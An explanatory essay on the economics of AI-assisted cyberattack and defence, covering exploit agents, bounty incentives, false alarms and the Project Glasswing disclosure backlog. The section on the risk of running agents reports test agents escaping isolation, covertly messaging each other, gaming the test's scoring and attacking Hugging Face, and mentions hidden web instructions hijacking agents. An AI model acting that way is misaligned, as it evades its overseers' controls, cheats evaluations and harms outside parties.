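Approval cuts the maintainer's exposure from 25% to 10% while the lead lasts, and makes no difference once the open-weight model catches up. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as the evidence on duplicate reports suggests, approval adds less, because the maintainer could find most of the attacker's discoveries with the open-weight model alone. Approval also matters less than whether the maintainer runs a model at all. In this example, a maintainer without approval who runs the open-weight model is much safer than one with approval who never runs anything.

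## Who has the money and the motive

Attackers and defenders put extra effort into a model only if they expect the result to be worth it, and people who run the same search can expect very different rewards. Smart contracts make the difference easy to measure because each contract holds a known amount of money, which a thief who finds a flaw can often take directly.

### A race between a thief and a bounty hunter

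*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes an agent called A1 that looks for profitable flaws in smart contracts. It reads the code, writes an exploit and runs it on a copy of the blockchain. If the exploit doesn't make money, the agent reads the error and tries again, up to a total of five tries. Gervais and Zhou tested it with six models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded on the first try in 14% of its runs and within five tries in 54%, at an average cost of $3.59 per run.

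Gervais and Zhou then asked who would profit if attackers and defenders both had this agent. In their model, a scan costs c, a fraction r of contracts is exploitable, and each side wins half the races to a flaw. An attacker who wins takes the full value of the contract, V. The "defender" is an outside researcher who scans other people's contracts and receives a bounty for each flaw, equal to a fraction b of V. The expected profit per scan is:

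*attacker: rV/2 − c*

*researcher: rbV/2 − c*

Setting each side's profit to zero and solving for V gives a break-even value of 2c/r for the attacker and 2c/(br) for the researcher. Gervais and Zhou set c at $3, r at 0.1% and b at 10%, so the attacker breaks even on a contract worth $6,000 and the researcher on one worth $60,000.

The second threshold is 1/b times the first, whatever a scan costs. If scans cost 30 cents, the thresholds would fall to $600 and $6,000, and the researcher would still need a contract ten times as valuable as the attacker would. Gervais and Zhou suggest that defenders could keep up if their costs fell tenfold, but that would work only if the attacker's costs stayed the same.

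The winner of a race can also spend the proceeds on more scans. At these rates, finding one flaw takes 1,000 scans on average, which cost $3,000. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty pays for about 3,300.

The attacker's advantage may be larger than the formulas imply. If researchers stop scanning contracts worth less than $60,000, an attacker no longer competes with them for those contracts. If there are no rival attackers either, the attacker wins every time and breaks even on contracts worth c/r, or $3,000.

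Two assumptions are too generous to both sides. The $3 scan is cheaper than o3-pro's average run, and the formulas assume that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. If each side instead found it 54% of the time, independently, the thresholds would rise to about $7,600 and $76,000, but the tenfold gap would remain.

A larger search gives a rough check on these numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that AI agents reviewed 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws, which makes r about 0.07%. GPT-5 would have taken $3,694 from the two contracts, at a cost of $3,476. An attacker who lost half the races would have lost money, and a researcher with a 10% bounty would have earned at most $369.

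Two flaws are too few to estimate how much attackers can expect to take, because a few large thefts make up most of the total. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 took in its tests. Anthropic cites Balancer, a currency-trading application that lost more than $120 million in November 2025 because of the way it rounded numbers. An attacker who can pay for thousands of fruitless scans has a better chance of finding a target that valuable.

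### When the owner does the scanning

The tenfold gap exists because a researcher who prevents a theft gets only a tenth of the money at risk. An owner who would lose the whole amount has at least as much reason to look for flaws as an attacker does. The owner can also scan the contract before putting it on the blockchain, when attackers can't yet exploit it.

Take a contract worth $10,000, with the same $3 scan and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw:

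| Who scans | Expected benefit | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, racing a researcher | $5.00 | $3 | $2.00 |
| Researcher with a 10% bounty | $0.50 | $3 | −$2.50 |
| Owner, before launch | $10.00 | $3 | $7.00 |

The owner's $10 is the expected loss that the scan prevents, assuming an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, the scan always works, and the repair costs nothing. Under the same assumptions, scanning pays for the owner of any contract worth more than $3,000, which is half the attacker's threshold in a race.

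Owners who don't want to run the agent themselves can change how they pay researchers. If this owner paid a researcher $4 to scan the contract, whether or not the scan found a flaw, the researcher would make $1 and the owner would still gain $6. Raising the bounty from 10% to 50% would also help, because it lowers the researcher's threshold from $60,000 to $12,000 and still leaves the owner half the contract's value. Gervais and Zhou therefore make a good case that a 10% bounty won't motivate strangers to check small contracts, but not that AI makes defence unprofitable.

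Outside smart contracts, owners often lose far more than the attacker gains. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which attackers used malicious software to lock files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to unlock them. Victims lost more than $4 billion, but the attackers received only about $250,000. If the victims had acted as one owner, they would have had about 16,000 times as much at stake as the attackers.

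### Why owners still spend too little

The victims of WannaCry didn't act as a single owner, and much of the damage from an attack may fall on people who have no say in a company's security. If the owner of a contract bears only a share s of the loss and customers bear the rest, the owner's threshold for a scan before launch is c/(sr). When s is 10%, the threshold rises from $3,000 to $30,000, so the owner has the same weak incentive as a researcher who gets a 10% bounty.

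Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, is an example. In 2017, attackers stole its records on about 148 million Americans through a known flaw that the company had failed to patch on one old application. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight weaknesses in how the company handled patches, but the company had not carried out the audit's recommendations. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 per victim. The breach cost the company more than that, since it also had other expenses, such as rebuilding its security division. But the victims face a risk of identity theft that the company doesn't have to budget for.

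Shared software creates a different problem, because many companies may depend on a program that none of them owns. Suppose 1,000 companies use a free program. A thorough search for flaws costs $20,000, and each company expects to lose $100 if nobody does it. Their combined expected loss is $100,000, so the search is well worth the money, but no single company will pay $20,000 to avoid a $100 loss, and each can hope that another will pay. The volunteers who maintain the program may lose nothing if an attacker exploits it. In Gervais and Zhou's formula, they are like researchers with a bounty of zero, for whom no contract is valuable enough to justify a scan. Many volunteers look for flaws anyway, for other reasons and in their spare time.

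Some companies spent little on security because they didn't expect anyone to attack them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls these "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. The paper argues that this was often a reasonable gamble. Attacks needed skilled people, many of whom could earn a good living legally, and there were more vulnerable companies than attackers had time for.

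Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this protection "attacker scarcity". As AI makes attacks cheaper, a small company can lose that protection without changing anything itself. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000, so an attacker expects $2,000 from it. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, it isn't worth attempting. If a model does most of that labour and the cost falls to $500, the company becomes a profitable target.

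The company's own incentive to spend rises at the same moment, but its managers may not notice until an attack succeeds. By then, many other companies may be trying to hire the same scarce specialists. Spending more doesn't always improve security quickly either. Before its breach, Equifax had spent two years trying to modernise its security and had still missed several of its main goals.

### Covering everything or choosing one target

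Even an owner with a strong incentive may be unable to afford enough AI. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attributes this to running costs. Most older security software needs little computation, so a company can run it on every machine it owns. The most capable AI models cost much more to run, and they do better the longer they run. A defender's bill therefore grows with the number of systems to protect, while an attacker can spend the same amount on a single target.

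Suppose a hypothetical company has 400 systems and an attacker spends $12,500 on one of them, the price of one attempt at AISI's 32-step practice attack. The company would need $5 million to match that on every system. If it has $400,000 to divide equally among them, it can spend only $1,000 on each, so the attacker outspends it 12.5 to one on the chosen target.

The attacker's advantage in results is smaller than its advantage in spending, because success rises with the logarithm of the budget. At AISI's hypothetical rate of 18 percentage points per tenfold increase, spending 12.5 times as much adds about 20 points. That is still a serious disadvantage for the company, especially since an attacker who fails on one system can move to another. The company could spend more on its most important systems, but that would leave others with less protection.

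Withers finds that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, and does not claim that attackers will necessarily win. According to Withers, the running-cost problem depends on how much future models gain from larger budgets. That problem matters most when attackers have plenty of money and a strong reason to choose a particular target.

### What falling prices change

One reply to Withers is that the defender's bill won't stay at $5 million for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, the company's $5 million search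 would cost about $385,000 after one year, which is within its budget.

The attacker also benefits from lower prices. A year later, the attacker's $12,500 and the company's $1,000 per system might each buy 13 times as much effort as before. The attacker would still have 12.5 times the company's budget for the chosen target, an advantage worth about 20 points under the logarithmic formula. Lower prices let the company match last year's attacks, but they don't by themselves help it catch up with an attacker whose dollar budget stays the same.

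The gap would close if the company could afford to find nearly every flaw, as Mozilla expects to do with Firefox. Withers doubts this will be possible for most complex software with current development methods, because the supply of flaws is effectively endless. Falling prices are therefore a strong answer to the running-cost argument only if Mozilla is right rather than Withers.

The 13-fold estimate may also be too optimistic for security work. Roodman and Bye used five tests, which covered mathematics, science and games but not cybersecurity. They found that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given level, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

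Buyers don't always spend less when a given level of performance gets cheaper. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed about 21,000 posted prices and found that the quality-adjusted price of AI roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's finding, because they looked for the cheapest way to get a fixed score, while Zhu's price per task includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. A maintainer who only needs last year's level of searching can expect large savings, but a security team that has to keep up with attackers using the newest models and the longest runs may save little.

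### Sharing the cost of a search

Defenders can also share the cost of a search. If 1,000 companies use the same program, they can split a $12,500 search and pay $12.50 each. Suppose 360 of the 400 systems in the example run only software this widely used, with one shared search for each, and the other 40 are unique to the company. The company's bill falls from $5 million to about $505,000, of which $500,000 is for the 40 unique systems.

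Withers points out that defenders can pool data and tools openly, while attackers often can't because they have to work in secret. Ten criminal groups may each pay to search the same program, but its users need to pay for only one good search and can then share the fix. Sharing is a better answer to the running-cost argument than falling prices, because it reduces only the defender's costs.

It works only for what companies have in common. Custom code, network settings and old machines that staff have forgotten about differ from one company to the next, so somebody has to check them separately. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes a similar distinction. AI tools for writing and reviewing code can work across many companies because most use the same few programming languages, but tools that track a company's machines or monitor its network have to fit its particular systems.

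Shared software is also a more attractive target. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program with 1,000 corporate users may be able to attack all of them, so it is worth spending much more on the search than if only one company used the program. Together, the users also have more to lose, but somebody has to collect their money and organise the work. A large software company can do this for its own products and include the cost in the price. A free program needs a foundation, a government or a wealthy user to do it.

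### What each side can spend and hope to gain

Almost any attacker or defender can afford a single long hacking run, which costs about $10. Larger budgets matter for people who need thousands of runs, expert staff or further training. Otherwise, people differ mainly in what they expect to gain and whether they have anyone to do the work.

| Actor | What they can spend | What they stand to gain or lose |
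|---|---|---|
| State | Large budgets, expert staff and months of work on one target | Secrets, or access to infrastructure for use in a conflict |
| Criminal group | Income from earlier crimes and some skilled staff | Ransoms and stolen money or data |
| Individual attacker | Modest sums and spare time | Smaller thefts |
| Large technology firm | Big security teams and computing budgets | Its business and the safety of millions of users |
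| Volunteer maintainer | Spare time and little money | Often nothing financially |
| Trailing-edge organisation | A small security budget and few specialists | Its own operations, plus customer losses it may not pay for |

States have the least need to make a profit. Withers describes dozens of Chinese government-backed projects to automate finding and exploiting flaws, and universities that study AI for cybersecurity and have ties to state hacking groups. A sophisticated state operation can take months and thousands of hours of labour and may never bring in any money. Gervais and Zhou's break-even point does not deter an attacker whose aim is disruption. Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine, for example, was disguised as a demand for ransom but gave victims no way to recover their files. It spread around the world and did more than $10 billion in damage.

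Criminal groups need to earn more than they spend, so they look for rich victims or cheap attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that Conti, a ransomware group, advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. This suggests that a shortage of skilled people limited how many attacks it could carry out. If AI can do part of that work, such a group could spend its income on more runs against more targets. Individuals have less to spend, but they need less expertise than before and can afford a single long run against a program they have downloaded.

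Large technology firms are the best-placed defenders. States routinely attack them, and they can pay for searches that may find nothing. Google, for instance, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the developers released the affected version. Some of these firms also employ teams that look for unknown flaws in other people's software. Smaller companies that use this software benefit when its makers fix the flaws.

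*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that a well-funded attacker could use AI to understand many small parts of a program in more detail than its volunteer maintainers do, even if they know the code better than anyone else. An attacker could also study how several programs interact, which the maintainer of one program may have no reason to check. Trailing-edge organisations can usually afford to run an AI agent on their systems, but they may have nobody who knows which system to test, can start the agent and has time to deal with what it finds.

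### Which attackers can get more out of a model

A state that cares about a target can probably get more out of a model than nearly any defender can. The most likely exceptions are the main products of large technology firms, where the maker has the source code, early access to the best models and enough money to search for months. These firms also have less important products and internal systems that get less attention, and Withers's argument about choosing one target applies fully to them.

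A criminal group is unlikely to outspend a large technology firm on the firm's main products, but it can easily outspend a volunteer maintainer. A sponsor who pays for the defensive search can reverse that advantage, because a foundation acting for thousands of users can justify a larger search than a group that expects to rob only a few of them.

Individual attackers have little chance of getting more out of the same model than a large firm or a well-funded open-source project can. They may do better than an unsponsored volunteer who has no time to search for flaws, and they can certainly do better than a trailing-edge organisation that runs no model at all. That organisation gets some protection when its suppliers search their own products, but nobody else will check its forgotten server or its custom payroll program. An attacker with $10 and a free evening can put more effort into finding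 flaws in those systems than their owner ever has.

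## Who can afford to fail

An attacker who needs to get in only once can use a model that usually fails. Suppose each attempt works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. An owner who lets a model write and install patches automatically can be harmed by a single bad patch. If each patch independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 200 patches break nothing is 0.99^200, or 13%.

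Better models don't quickly remove this difference. The attacker would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had only a 1% chance of working, while the owner would need each patch to be 99.99% safe for a 98% chance of breaking nothing.

The comparison sets a strict standard for the owner because it counts even one bad patch as failure. On average, only two of the 200 patches would break something. An owner who can undo a bad patch within minutes may accept that in exchange for 198 repairs, but a hospital whose patient records go offline may not.

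### When attempts fail together

The attacker's 98% is too high if runs tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose 90% of companies are impossible for a model to break into, and it succeeds in 20% of its attempts on the other 10%. Its average success rate is still 2%. But 200 attempts on one company have only about a 10% chance of success, because repetition helps only if that company is vulnerable. One attempt on each of 200 companies still has a 98% chance of breaking into at least one. A criminal willing to rob any company therefore gains much more from repeated attempts than a spy who wants the files of a particular ministry.

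Clustered mistakes change the patching figure too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model analyzes a program incorrectly, in which case a fifth of its patches break something, and that otherwise none do. Each patch still has a 99% chance of being safe, but the chance that 200 patches to that program break nothing rises from 13% to 95%. In the other 5% of cases, about 40 of the 200 patches break something.

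### The case that AI favours attackers for now

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, first published April 2025, later revised) argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. One reason it gives is that defensive tools can also be used to attack. But others cite the same fact to show that hidden capability helps both sides, so that fact can't settle which side gains more.

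Their case therefore depends mainly on how the two sides differ. Attackers can rerun or adjust a failed attack with little effort or expense, whereas one missed intrusion can defeat a defence. AI is also better at providing the scale attackers want than the reliability defenders want. Fixes take a long time to install, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days in hospitals. They add that if attacks get cheaper and defence gets more expensive, poorer organisations may give up some protections, which would make attacks on them even more profitable.

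They expected this advantage to fade as defenders got early access to new models, used AI to prove that software was secure, and benefited from harsher penalties for attackers.

In September 2025, Withers made the related argument that unintended behavior by AI systems is less of a problem for an attacker who doesn't mind harming bystanders. This would hold even if both sides could repeat their attempts for free, because the damage comes from what the system does when it goes wrong.

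Guo and colleagues found no demonstrated effect of AI on writing or installing fixes, but AI agents now write many correct patches, along with some that only look correct. They also suggested that AI's randomness might lead attackers and defenders to find different flaws, but the duplicate reports that Samba and Linux developers now receive suggest that the two sides' searches overlap quite a lot.

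The most direct challenge comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a November study of Project Glasswing. It compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian ones that did not have it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

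The share fell because more flaws were disclosed while the number exploited stayed the same, so the fall doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. If attackers exploit 10 of 100 disclosed flaws in one period and 10 of 300 in the next, the share falls by two-thirds even though they exploited just as many. The result does suggest that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers exploit more flaws. But it applies to some of the world's best-funded defenders, who had a model that most attackers couldn't use, so it is a poor guide to what happens in a hospital.

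In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter still concluded in July 2026 that the short-term effect favours attackers, largely because attacks cost much less than defence. Balassone and colleagues (2025) had examined the claim that attackers can tolerate more failures, and interpreted their matches between AI agents as a sign of near-parity. But their 15-minute matches left attackers little time to fail and try again, so the experiment barely tests the claim.

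### The cost of false alarms

A detector that is nearly always right can still overwhelm security staff with false alarms. Suppose a company's detector examines 100,000 events a day, ten of which belong to a real attack, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events. Each day, the staff get about 100 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If the detector blocks whatever it flags, it also interrupts about 100 legitimate actions a day.

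Software maintainers have had a similar problem with AI-written bug reports. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Happe and colleagues report that the share of curl's security reports that were valid fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. Maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from about seven. If each review took three hours, finding one would have taken 60 hours, up from 20.

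The people who sent these reports lost little when they were wrong. A model can write a plausible report in seconds, and the maintainer then spends hours or days checking it. While curl paid bounties, somebody could send dozens of bad reports and still profit if one was accepted. An outside researcher is nominally a defender, but here can fail as freely as an attacker, and the maintainers lose the time.

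The curl project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. In April, curl's founder wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem. Stenberg was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, but they were much better. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%. The 5% figure for curl dates from 2025, so it is out of date as evidence of what AI does to maintainers.

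Better reports did not make the work easier. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the reports were detailed and long. If 15% of the reports are real, a team that reads one a day confirms about one vulnerability a week and has to study the other six reports closely enough to reject them.

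Many of the rejected reports still describe something worth fixing. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg sorts 45 findings from an AI scan of the code:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

An attacker would have little use for 40 of these findings, but a maintainer can improve the program by fixing 36 of them. The remaining finding was dangerous because its recommended fix would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A human review with AI help produced a similar mix. Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026 describes a list of 22 issues from a security engineer who had spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models. At that point the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

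Asking for proof reduces the burden on maintainers but doesn't eliminate it. A reproducer is a script or an input that is supposed to trigger the reported bug, so maintainers should be able to confirm the bug by running it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a November study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.1% of other reproducers.

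Attackers can exploit this workload by sending maintainers patches that secretly add a flaw. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated defences detected only about 62% of such attempts, and the attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence. If detections were independent at that rate, an attacker who sent five malicious patches would have a 91% chance of getting at least one past the automated checks. A human reviewer with enough time might still catch it.

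Missing a flaw can cost a defender far more than a false alarm. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a flaw in how two components interacted, and thieves stole more than $100 million in bitcoin. An attacker whose model misses the same flaw loses only the cost of the search.

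### When the attacker can't afford to fail

The calculation that gives the attacker a 98% chance assumes that failures have no consequences. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The owner can then lock the intruder out, repair the flaw, and share details of the attacker's tools so that other companies can block them. A state that has spent months finding an unknown flaw may lose it through one careless attempt.

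Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability *q*, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of getting in before getting caught is then

p / (p + q)

With *p* at 2% and a limit of 200 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt gets the attacker caught | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
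| 20% | 9% |

A defence that catches only one attempt in 20 removes most of the benefit of repetition. It also changes which kind of elicitation is useful. At that detection rate, extra attempts add almost nothing after the first few dozen, but an attacker who practises elsewhere until the success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 10% raises the chance of succeeding before detection from 29% to 67%.

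Defenders don't always detect attacks in time. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems, in which AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions. But according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the intruders reached five customer datasets.

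An attacker may also succeed after being detected. In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after a campaign of almost five months. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the campaign began in June, when an employee downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its currency. In September they tricked another engineer with a fake job interview, and in October they reached the wallets.

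In the formula's terms, Binance caught the attackers once but did not shut them out. Binance says it also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats during the year. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, but North Korea denies the accusation. If the FBI is right, the harsher penalties that Guo and colleagues hope for would do little to deter such attackers, because their own government is unlikely to arrest them.

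Defenders can often choose a setting where failure does little harm. A network's owner can build a replica and let a model attack it 200 times, with the same 98% chance of finding a way in and no alarms to worry about. Defenders can also test patches before installing them. If the tests catch nine out of ten bad patches, each installed patch has roughly a 0.1% chance of breaking something instead of 1%, and the chance that 200 patches break nothing rises from 13% to 82%. The tests have to be good, though, because many wrong patches pass ordinary tests.

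The cost of failure therefore depends on the task and where it takes place:

| Task and setting | Who does it | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a downloaded program for flaws | Either side | Computation |
| Attacking a replica of a private network | Its owner | Computation and some staff time |
| Attacking thousands of poorly monitored companies | Criminals | Very little |
| Breaking into one well-monitored network | States and ambitious criminals | Alarms, lost access and exposed tools |
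| Reporting a suspected flaw | Outside researchers | Little to the researcher, hours for the maintainer |
| Patching or blocking traffic on a live system | Its owner | Possible loss of service |

Guo and colleagues are right about criminals who attack many weak targets and owners who must act on live systems. Their argument doesn't apply to the search for flaws in shared software, where both sides can fail in private.

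### The risk of running the agents

A defender can also be harmed by the agents it runs. The Hugging Face intrusion started as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, the kind of work that measures or closes an elicitation gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with help from Redwood Research, describes the intrusion. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw to obtain a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the given flaw could not be exploited.

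OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly assumed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

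The agents' attempts were far from independent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks they couldn't have reached separately. The sampling formula would understate what such a group can do, because it leaves out what agents learn from each other's failures.

In large-scale testing, the one-success calculation also works against the tester. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping its test environment and causing harm, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 63%. More runs and larger budgets can't raise the score on an impossible task, but they give the agents more chances to try something their operator never intended. OpenAI shares this problem with Anthropic, whose agents have also broken out of test environments and compromised outside services, according to Happe and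 colleagues.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

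The case supports Withers's argument about reliability, whatever the court decides. A company that tests agents lawfully has to answer for what they do outside the test. A criminal whose agent attacks the wrong company has committed another crime, which may not matter much to someone who already planned to commit one. But attackers' agents can also fail in ways that hurt their operators. Happe and colleagues note that a website can contain hidden instructions that redirect an agent scanning it, so an intruder's agent may end up under someone else's control.

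Attackers can also take over a defender's AI. At Binance, they used a compromised computer and one of the company's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that this was the only new element in the attack and that none of the other steps required a model. The whole $6.3 billion loss should not be attributed to the tool, since the attackers might have reached those machines another way. But an agent that can reach many of a company's computers is useful to anyone who gains control of it.

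Binance responded by spending more on AI-based detection. A company can keep most agents away from its live systems by running them on replicas. But an agent that has to stop an attack in progress needs the power to block accounts and change settings on the real network, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same power.

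## Whether defenders can turn more findings into fixes

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Somebody has to confirm the flaw is real, tell the people responsible for the code, write and test a repair, and release it. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Better elicitation mainly increases the number of findings, so the protection it adds depends on the slowest of the later steps.

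### From a finding to an installed fix

Models have made it much easier to prove that a flaw exists. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of a researcher's job and now takes "a prompt or two". Judging how much a flaw matters is harder. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Anthropic's Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A team that relied on the model's ratings would treat almost every flaw as urgent.

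Models can also draft repairs, but people still have to check them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on patching six complex flaws, using accounts approved for security work. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Those flaws were unusually difficult, so routine repairs probably go better. When Anthropic sent curl a batch of findings in November, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

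Installing the fix is the step that depends least on the model. A company has to test the update with its other programs, then wait until it can restart the machines. A model can run tests on a replica or list the affected computers, but it can't make it safe to switch off a hospital's records system at noon. Even flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to research by Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

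### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, is the best-documented case. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners found most of these in their own software.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

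Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, or 14%. Comparing the 75 patches with the 10,000 flaws makes the repair rate look far worse than it was. Anthropic said the rate was low because many of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average includes only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

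The first of these reasons explains less as time passes. The table compares Anthropic's May counts for flaws of all severities with the 2 November counts on its disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

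The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over the period, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At three a day, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years.

That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because some of the reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some are false alarms. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, only 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The confirmed findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

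In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company too was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models found. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings directly to projects that ask for them, which gets reports out faster but moves much of the checking to the maintainers.

This service sent curl's maintainers the 45 findings they had to sort in a single email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 reports into curl's public tracker over several days to ease the load on the team. The five confirmed vulnerabilities were all of low severity, and 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the exercise. The team was already short of time. Over the summer, Stenberg had announced a break for the maintainers and postponed a release by two weeks. Since 26 October,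 curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help, even though this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

Ignoring the reports would be risky. Someone at Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely because so many conditions must be met, but the maintainers still rated the flaw's severity high and fixed it.

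### What the public ledger leaves out

The harshest assessment of Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. It examined Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed and compares them with the 37,966 possible flaws, calling the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries:

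| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
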